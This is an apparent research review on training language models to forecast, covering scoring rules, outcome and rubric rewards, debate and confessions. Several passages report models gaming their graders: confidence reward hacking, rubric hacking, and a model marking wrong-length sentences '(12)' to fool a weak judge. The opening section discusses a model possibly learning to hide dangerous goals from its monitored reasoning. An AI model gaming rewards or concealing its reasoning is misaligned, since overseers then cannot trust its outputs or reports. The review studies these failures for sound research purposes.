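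Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect, but both measurements could miss a small, specific one. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those trajectories. That is 15 trajectories in a million (the review says 150, apparently a slip), far too few to change the average reward noticeably. Over a very long training run, the model might still learn not to mention the goal, without any change in the rest of its reasoning or its test scores. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the model had learned to hide something like this.

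The main uncertainty is therefore how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. OpenAI ran experiments, nearly all of which applied such pressure to more samples than the released models' training had, and found no substantial change in the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties. But the experiments didn't test rare admissions, which might change under much weaker pressure than general tone does.

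A grader's preference for plausible stories would probably be easier to find than this. It would affect many ordinary forecasts rather than a few strange ones, so it should show up in OpenAI's comparison of rewards given with and without access to the reasoning. But the published checks were about monitorability, and nobody seems to have tested whether the affected models gave base rates less weight.

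The mistake is not especially hard to prevent. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests changing only the reasoning in a random sample of trajectories and checking whether the reward changes. Reading 100 random samples of the reward code's input would probably also have revealed the larger leak.

But keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models leave things out of their reasoning. Those models don't sharply separate thinking from answering, and sometimes think in the answer, so rewards for how an answer reads can shape the thinking too. If this is right, a model whose graders like a good story in the answer may learn to reason in stories, even if no grader sees its reasoning.

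## Does rewarding only outcomes produce better inference?

Developers can keep graders' preferences out of training by rewarding a model only when its answer proves right. Similarly, in the forecasting tournament, people judged on accuracy made better forecasts than people judged on their reasoning. But rewarding outcomes requires an exact rule for scoring answers against what happened, and some rules that look reasonable make a model overconfident.

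### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening, and a model says the chance is q. If the event happens, the squared gap is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, the gap is q². The model's expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

As in the screening example, the model can avoid only the second term, so it gets its best expected score by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper." Nobody has to know p to use the rule, because it only compares forecasts with what happened.

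It is easy to invent a rule that isn't proper, such as rewarding the model with the probability it gave to whatever happened. For an event with a 60% chance, an honest forecast of 60% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but a forecast of 100% earns 0.6. A model trained this way would learn to say 0% or 100% about everything. Using the logarithm of that probability as the reward instead gives the log score, which is proper and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

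### Right-or-wrong rewards and confidence

DeepSeek's accuracy reward for mathematics depended on the answer, not on the model's stated confidence. Under a rule that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while an honest "I don't know" scores 0. A model therefore does best by always guessing, and it loses nothing by sounding certain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised a small model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident.

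Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model should therefore state its true confidence, which leaves p², and it should choose the answer most likely to be right, because that makes p² as large as possible.

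They trained a small model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions, so some were hard to answer with any confidence. The calibration error in the table comes from grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
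|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reward with a Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 37% of its answers wrong and had a Brier score of 0.37, the score it would get by claiming to be 100% sure every time. Adding a Brier term to the reward removed nearly all of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.21 after training with the Brier term added.

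Small changes to the formula can favor wrong answers. With only the Brier term, a model can get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can happen in practice. Damani and colleagues point out that replacing the Brier term with the log score is also risky. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, below the 0 for a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence. Yes-or-no forecasts avoid this problem because the question fixes the event and the model chooses only the probability.

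Even the correct formula gives a weak signal on hard questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a model on about 52,000 questions drawn from the news, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. With the reward that Damani and colleagues used, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. It gained little by trying, because an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.05² = 0.0025 on average. When Chandak and colleagues counted correctness twice, the same answer earned 0.0525 on average, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of responses. Accuracy improved and the Brier score was as good as before. Rewarding correctness alone gave poor calibration here too.

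*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that these rewards can also act only on confidence values that the model writes. If a model writes 95% in every attempt at a question, training has no lower number to reinforce.

### Training on events that have already happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model to forecast. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and later added about 100,000 program-generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned, stated a probability and received the negative of its Brier score as a reward. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

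| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Combining forecasts explains only part of the improvement, since a single forecast from a model trained on the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. The trained model beat o1, which was probably much larger, but the market did much better than both.

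A proper scoring rule wasn't enough to prevent overconfidence. The training algorithm that DeepSeek used divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, which can undo the scoring rule's effect. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model writes two responses, one saying 0% and the other 10%. The 0% response scores 0.01 better the nine times in ten that the event doesn't happen and 0.19 worse the one time it does, so on average it scores 0.01 worse, as it should. But with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap, whatever its size, into +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one. The 0% response then gets +1 nine times in ten and −1 once, so training favours it.

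The models behaved as expected from this example. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were in the lowest or highest tenth. One model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although it described this in its reasoning as only extremely unlikely.

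Removing the division also made some responses turn into gibberish or switch between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues therefore deducted reward for nonsense and for missing explanations. Their scorer could also add reward for the quality of an explanation, so the experiment wasn't a pure test of outcome rewards.

A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), was closer to one. It rewarded only the final probability, using the log score. A separate model read later news and decided whether each event had happened, without seeing the forecasts or the reasoning. The model's mistakes add noise to the reward, but it can't favour a forecast for coming with a good story.

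After training on 5,120 questions, the forecasting model improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model seven times its size, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. The trained model's starting score, though, was barely better than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always predicting 50%.

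### Do outcome-trained forecasters use base rates?

A third experiment lets us compare a trained model with a simple base rate. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events, using five proper scoring rules as rewards. With the Brier reward, the model's score on 965 new questions improved from 0.186 to 0.165.

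In the training questions, 27.0% of the events happened, and in the test questions 28.5% did. Someone who ignored the details and said 27% every time would have scored

0.285 × 0.715 + (0.27 − 0.285)² ≈ 0.204.

The model was 0.018 better than this before training and 0.039 better afterwards. The details of the cases were therefore useful to it, and training roughly doubled its advantage.

Much of that gain probably came from assigning better probabilities to roughly the same ranking of events. The chance that the model ranked an event that happened above one that didn't rose only from 0.725 to 0.751, while its calibration error fell by about half, from 0.110 to 0.057. Its forecasts also moved towards lower probabilities, so it seems to have learned, among other things, that most events in questions like these don't happen. That is a base rate for news questions as a whole, and a model could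 learn it by lowering all its forecasts, without looking for a comparison class that suits the case.

Hardly anyone has measured this directly. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) comes closest. It uses an automated evaluator to mark six features of a forecasting model's reasoning, including whether it mentions a baseline probability or a typical frequency. A phrase such as "rare event" is enough to count as a mention, and a mention doesn't show whether the comparison class was sensible or whether the rate affected the forecast.

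The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

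Another comparison, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the comparison required extrapolating from human forecasts collected in 2024. It suggests that AI may have an advantage on questions generated from data series, because those involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates, but it doesn't test that explanation. The top system also searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, so its success is weak evidence of what outcome rewards contributed.

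### The case for grading steps

The best evidence for grading reasoning steps comes from mathematics. When Uesato and colleagues rewarded only final answers in 2022, about a fifth of the solutions with right answers contained a bad step. To reduce this to a few per cent, they needed either human feedback on the steps or a reward model whose scores resembled that feedback.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two reward models on mathematics problems. They trained one on human labels for about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions, and the other on whether final answers were right. They then used each to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The step-trained model's picks were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other's. The two had learned from different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment with matched solutions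 also favoured step labels.

This is a real advantage, because step labels show where a wrong solution failed and whether a right one contains mistakes that cancelled out.

But these graders were checking whether steps were correct. Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues used known answers to find solutions that their reward model had rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, and made a point of labelling them. Graders of forecasts usually can't check steps like this, so their step grades may measure plausibility instead of correctness.

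Later models showed that step labels aren't necessary for getting right answers. DeepSeek's model made large gains in mathematics with rewards for answers and format alone. Those gains don't show whether the steps behind the answers were sound, which Uesato and colleagues also measured in their own models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, training on outcomes changed which outputs a model favoured but not how it internally represented reasoning errors.

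### Luck, delay and leaked answers

When only outcomes are rewarded, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a good inference that reaches the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, a model with worthless reasoning can still be right half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Chandak and colleagues used open questions partly for this reason, since a guess is unlikely to correctly name, for example, Ukraine's next prime minister. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes the opposite problem, that a well-supported forecast can turn out wrong.

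The effect of luck averages out over many cases, but sometimes slowly. In the invented bankruptcy example, it takes about 65 resolved cases before the base-rate style's lead over the story style is likely to be twice its standard error. The combined style's lead over the base-rate style is much smaller, so reaching the same threshold takes about 475 cases. Outcome rewards should therefore correct large overreactions fairly quickly, but they need far more data to teach a modest adjustment from 10% to 20%. A grader who knew the right likelihood ratio could notice that the adjustment was missing from a single case.

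Still, noise in outcome rewards is usually easier to deal with than bias in graders, because the average reward gets closer to the truth as more cases resolve. Collecting more grades from biased graders doesn't remove their bias. The danger is learning too much from too few outcomes. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalises it.

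Outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions and waits for the answers, and its forecasts improved after eight days of training. Most other researchers use past events that happened after the model's training data ends, so the outcomes are already known but the model hasn't seen them. This works for questions that resolve within weeks or months, but a question about 2050 has no answer yet.

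Using past events also lets answers leak into training. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions their program had selected contained their own answers. When they trained on questions without removing the leaks, the model got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of working it out. Turtel and colleagues had to show each question only once in their Polymarket experiment, because on a second pass the model had already learned the outcome.

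An incomplete check causes a similar problem, as it did for the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. So an outcome reward is independent of appearances only if the check establishes the outcome.

### Right answers without useful reasoning

Even a perfect check scores only the answer, which may not depend on the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test what happens to reasoning when only the answer is rewarded.

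Causal importance is about whether the model uses its reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each piece of text and recorded how probable the model's final answer was at that point. The score is

causal importance = average over all k of D(p_k, p_T),

where p_k is the probability of the answer after k pieces, p_T is the probability after the whole text, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is already 95% sure before it writes anything and stays there, the score is close to 0.

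Sufficiency measures whether a reader could use the reasoning. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the text and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 if they differ, because complete reasoning should already contain everything in the question that matters.

They then trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency on 17. On a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate grids. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

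The likely reason is that the model could learn many of these puzzles without writing out any reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained it to answer immediately, it did about as well as it did when trained with reasoning on the puzzles where both measures ended up low. On the puzzles where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning gave an advantage of about 18 percentage points. This fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning matters most when a model can't reach the answer without it.

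Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to show the model worked reasoning by a stronger model, with the answers removed, before outcome training. On eight puzzles where both measures had been near zero, 64 examples raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. With enough examples, accuracy also improved, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The other was to add one of the two measures to the reward, which improved both measures and left accuracy about the same.

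Adding sufficiency to the reward grades reasoning without judging whether it sounds right, and the screening example shows how this could help. If a second model sees the story about the positive test but not the question, it will probably answer 90%, because the story leaves out that only 1% of people have the condition. If it sees the question as well, it should answer 9%. The answers differ, so the story scores 0, while the count scores 1. But this works only if the second model uses the base rate when it sees it, because if it answers 90% both times, the story also scores 1.

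Causal importance has a different weakness. *Why2Speak* found that a model can depend on having some reasoning, regardless of its content.

### Does monitorability come free?

Other research seems more favourable to outcome rewards. Several groups had noticed that monitorability often improves early in training with these rewards, even though nobody rewards it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this is by training two small models on mathematics, coding, science and following instructions, separately and in combination.

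The researchers gave the models questions with hints and asked a monitor to tell from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their main score is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

| Training questions | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
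|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability improved in most cases, but the gains came mostly early in training, similar to the plateau in Anthropic's hint experiments. They also depended on the training questions. For one model, training on science made its reasoning on coding questions harder to monitor. Capability and monitorability were only weakly related and sometimes moved in opposite directions.

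These results conflict less with those of Yu and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to a stronger dependence on the reasoning. A model can mention the professor's hint more often even if it still settles on its answer before it starts writing.

The starting models differed too. Xiong and colleagues used models that had already learned to write long reasoning, while Yu and colleagues deliberately chose models that hadn't. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning that began with low scores rarely improved, and a few dozen good examples made a large difference. Outcome rewards may therefore mostly strengthen useful reasoning habits that a model already has. If a model rarely looks for a comparison class before training, a Brier reward will have few examples of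 this to reinforce.

Nobody seems to have applied either measure from Yu and colleagues to a model trained on forecasts. But Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five scoring rules suggests that outcome rewards leave much of the reasoning unconstrained. All five rules reward honest probabilities, yet the average response was about 360 tokens (pieces of text) under one rule and 2,700 under another. The model with the shorter responses had a slightly better Brier score, 0.168 against 0.173. Each rule had only one main training run, so the difference in length may be partly chance, but at least some of the extra tokens probably did not improve the forecast.

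## What can be graded when the outcome cannot be checked?

Developers can't use outcome rewards for many important questions because they won't learn the outcomes in time. A forecast about 2050 can't be checked for decades. A government that follows a piece of policy advice never learns what would have happened otherwise, and a doctor may never see a patient again after making a diagnosis. To train models on such questions, developers have to grade something else, and that grade must still track accuracy after a model has learned to score well on it. This is harder than tracking accuracy in rationales that weren't written to score well.

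### Separate ratings and a fixed rule

People are better at noticing cues than at combining them, so graders could rate several features of a rationale and let a formula combine the ratings. Employers do something similar in structured interviews. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that the interviewer first rates several key traits in a standard way, then bases the final evaluation on those ratings.

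*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well different hiring methods predict job performance. Structured interviews correlate with performance at 0.42 on average, the highest of any method it lists, and unstructured interviews at 0.19. A much-cited 1998 summary gave 0.51 and 0.38. People who get hired differ less from one another than applicants do, which weakens correlations. The 1998 figures were too high because earlier reviewers had often overcorrected for this.

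Results also vary a lot between settings. In about one setting in ten, the correlation for structured interviews is probably below 0.18, so a structured interview in a bad setting does about as well as an average unstructured one.

Scoring may not be the only reason structured interviews work better, because they usually also ask better questions. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, analysed 245 correlations from 86,311 people and found that the content of an interview mattered as well as its structure. So a fixed rule for grading rationales will probably help only if it combines the right features.

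The 12 qualities that Li and colleagues used show what separate ratings might look like. Their list separates correctness from plausibility, so a rule could give plausibility no weight. But this works only if graders can rate correctness without letting how plausible the rationale sounds influence them.

### A rubric for one forecast

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points. Suppose the question is whether a planned undersea rail tunnel will open within 20 years, and a grader gives one point for each of these:

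1. The rationale names a comparison class.
2. It states how often the outcome occurred in that class.
3. It gives a source for the frequency.
4. It names a way in which this case differs from the class.
5. It gives a reason for the size of the adjustment.
6. The final probability follows from the frequency and the adjustment.

A model could write this (the numbers here are invented):

> According to the national transport database, 45 of the 50 road tunnels that cities approved in the 1990s opened within 20 years, which is 90%. This tunnel is longer than most of them. Of the ten longest tunnels in the group, eight opened in time, so the chance is about 80%.

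This rationale scores six out of six, but city road tunnels are a poor guide to undersea rail tunnels. Suppose only 6 of 20 earlier undersea rail tunnels opened within 20 years. Then the rationale starts from 90% when a much closer comparison class would give 30%.

A grader could catch this by testing the stated frequency on similar cases that have already resolved. Someone who has seen only the question, and not the rationale, lists the closest past cases. The grader then works out the Brier score that the rationale's frequency would have earned on them. For the 20 undersea tunnels:

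Saying 90% every time: 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57  
Saying 30% every time: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so using road tunnels as the comparison class was worse than using none. When the gap is this large, the grader can withhold the first two points.

Someone still has to decide which cases are closest, but they do so before a persuasive rationale can influence them. The check doesn't work for events with no close precedent. It also doesn't show whether the model invented its figures, so the grader still has to open the source.

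### How models learn the rubric

Developers already use rubrics to train models on questions that have no single right answer. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on medical and science questions. They also had three stronger models mark the same responses, but didn't use those marks in training.

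At each stage, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the response met only some of the criterion's requirements. In another 21%, the judge checked only whether the response was on the right general topic, a test the road tunnels would pass because they are tunnels.

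A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. In the medical run with the better training judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less factually correct, less relevant and much less concise.

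The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding faults. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria for correctness and avoiding faults fell slightly. The first five items of the tunnel rubric have the same weakness, since a model can satisfy them by adding text.

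Judging without a rubric is itself grading by overall impression, so the 78.4% doesn't prove the original responses were better. But the trained model's responses also contained more incorrect claims, which suggests the responses did get worse.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that the damage appears late in training. They tested a model on new medical questions every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at about 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, so a developer who watched only the training judge would have had no sign of the decline.

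Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. For their largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 without the remedy.

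Developers can also look at each component of the score separately. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports that some component scores fall systematically while the total rises. If the score for choosing a relevant comparison class fell as the total rose, developers would have good reason to stop training and fix the rubric.

### Fitting the grader to resolved questions

A developer can fit the weights in a rubric to questions whose outcomes are known, rather than rely on anyone's judgement. A feature then gets weight only if it correlates with accuracy, so a vivid causal story that doesn't improve forecasts would get none, however much people like it. Karvetski and colleagues' formula for grading forecasters' rationales was fitted this way and did fairly well.

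In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answer each question and several logically related ones, giving a probability and a rationale for each. They trained a smaller language model to read all the rationales and probabilities and give revised probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy on resolved questions, consistency between related answers and staying close to the original forecasts.

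On questions published after the training questions had resolved, the reader improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%). When Yuan and colleagues removed the rationales and left only the probabilities, the improvement was 2.7%. The rationales therefore contained useful information that the probabilities didn't, and a model could learn to extract it. Some of the gain may come from having several forecasts, since averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%.

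This reader produces forecasts rather than grades, but a developer could use its probability in place of a missing outcome and reward another model for giving a similar one. If the reader's input also included that model's rationale, the model could earn reward by writing a rationale that moved the reader's probability toward its own.

In Chang and colleagues' tournament, rewarding the process score led to worse forecasts than rewarding accuracy, even though half of the score had been fitted to past accuracy. Weights fitted before anyone was rewarded for the features may stop predicting accuracy once the rewards begin. Developers would therefore need to keep adding newly resolved questions and refitting the grader to rationales that models wrote while training against it.

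It is also uncertain whether the weights transfer to questions that take years to resolve, because Yuan and colleagues' test questions all resolved within months. The features of a good forecast can differ between settings, as hedging did between the forecasting site and the financial analysts. Researchers could test the transfer by fitting a grader to questions that resolved within a month and trying it on old questions that took five or ten years. If the weights failed on the slower questions, nobody should trust them on questions about 2050.

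### The base rate and both sides

A grader who sees only one rationale has nothing to compare it with. Developers could give the grader the base rate and the strongest argument for each answer. This should help most when a story is convincing mainly because no one has mentioned the alternative.

Supplying the number may not be enough, though. In Dana and colleagues' study, interviewers who knew each student's past grades still predicted less accurately after an interview. Adding the opposing case helped Palta and colleagues' readers only on general knowledge questions.

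In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

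Much of this benefit may come from the debaters' ability to quote a story the judge had not read. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also found that debate beat the judge answering alone when only the debaters had read the text. When the judge had the same information, the results were mixed. Long-range forecasts are closer to the second situation, because the debaters and the judge can read the same news and no passage in it contains the answer.

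Hearing both sides can also make an unlikely event seem like a toss-up. If an event has a 2% chance and two good arguments move the judge to 50%, the expected Brier score rises from about 0.02 to 0.25. The judge would probably be safer starting from the base rate and then saying how far each argument should move the estimate. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, with a likelihood ratio for each argument.

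### Checking forecasts against each other

Forecasts on related questions should be consistent with each other, and a grader can check this without knowing any outcome. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model put a 40.00% chance on a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% on the range next to it, and 81.67% on the two ranges combined. The first two chances add up to 78.33%, not 81.67%. At the model's prices, someone could buy a bet that pays $1 on each separate range, sell a bet that pays $1 on the combined range, and make about 3 cents whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

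This kind of check can expose base-rate neglect. In the earlier bankruptcy example, 30% of companies had lost their finance director. The story style gave those companies a 70% chance of bankruptcy and the rest 5%, which implies an overall rate of

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 24.5%.

If the same model, asked separately, puts the overall rate at 10%, its answers contradict each other. The combined style, which gave 20% and 6%, implies about 10% and passes. But someone who ignores the resignations and forecasts 10% for every company also passes, as does a model that wrongly puts the overall rate at 25%, provided its forecasts are consistent with that rate. The check can detect when a model's forecasts ignore its own estimate of the base rate, but it can't supply the correct rate when that estimate is wrong.

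*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared two estimates of the same probability from seven recent models, one given directly and one built up from parts, on questions where the right probabilities were known. Within every model, larger disagreements between the two tended to go with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since two very different estimates of one probability can't both be right. A disagreement also doesn't show which estimate to trust. Where the two disagreed most, the direct estimates were further from the truth on average for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the built-up estimates were further off for Claude Haiku 5.5.

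A grader can treat inconsistent forecasts as a warning sign, but rewarding consistency may not make forecasts more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested a range of models with ten kinds of consistency check. Failing a check on conditional probabilities correlated with worse Brier scores, at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the link arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy didn't reliably improve.

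A model can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question, so training on consistency alone could teach it to give uninformative answers. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by also scoring the model on resolved questions.

These checks are useful because they work however far off the outcome is. Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028. Chandak and colleagues used these to test the model they had trained on news questions. Training reduced the guaranteed profit from betting against the model by 15%, but the model got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. So training on short-term outcomes seems to make longer-term forecasts slightly more consistent, but we don't yet know whether it makes them more accurate.

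Andrews and Sarkar also found that forecasts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more consistent when the prompt included counts of how often past returns had fallen in each range. Forecasts became less consistent when the prompt included the company's name and a news headline, or a user's remark that their gut feeling was 70%. This resembles the effect of stories on people, but a headline could make forecasts less consistent and still make them more accurate. Telling the model to count past returns itself also made its forecasts less consistent, so asking for base rates did not work as well as supplying them.

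### Grading a separate explanation

Developers can leave the chain of thought ungraded and instead grade something the model writes afterwards. OpenAI has tried this with "confessions", in which the model finishes a task and then reports whether it did what it was asked. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps its reward for the task even if it admits to cheating.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that grading a model's confessions works because an honest confession is usually easier to write and verify than a convincing lie. In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge got worse at noticing failures in the letters, but the accuracy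 of the model's confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same weak judge graded them.

In a confession, a model could report whether it found the base rate for its forecast in a source or made it up. Confessions suit this case well because a model that invented a number may be able to report it. Barak and colleagues report that models are more likely to fail to confess when they are confused than when they broke the rules on purpose, so confessions are poorly suited to ordinary base-rate neglect. For example, a model that mistakes a test's 90% detection rate for the patient's chance of being ill has not detected an error that it could confess.

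Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Monitors trying to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues see the two as complementary, which is a good reason to keep graders away from the chain of thought while using confessions.

In earlier work at OpenAI, Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write easily checked solutions to school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that it also accepted. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. As training went on, people with limited time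 judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately.

Training for solutions that were both right and easy to check raised accuracy only about half as much as training for right answers alone. A developer might avoid some of this loss by letting the model reason freely and then write a separate explanation for the verifier. The sneaky prover could also be useful for forecasts, because it would produce rationales like the one about road tunnels for the verifier to learn from. But the verifier has to be trained on solutions labeled right or wrong, so for forecasts it would have to learn from resolved questions, which raises the same doubt about whether what it learns applies to 2050.

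A separate explanation may not show how the model reached its conclusion, but checking it would still be worthwhile, since a sound argument supports its conclusion either way. A reader can confirm that every step of a mathematical argument follows, but a forecast also depends on judgements about which comparison class to use and how much to adjust, so its explanation can be easy to follow and still be hard to check.
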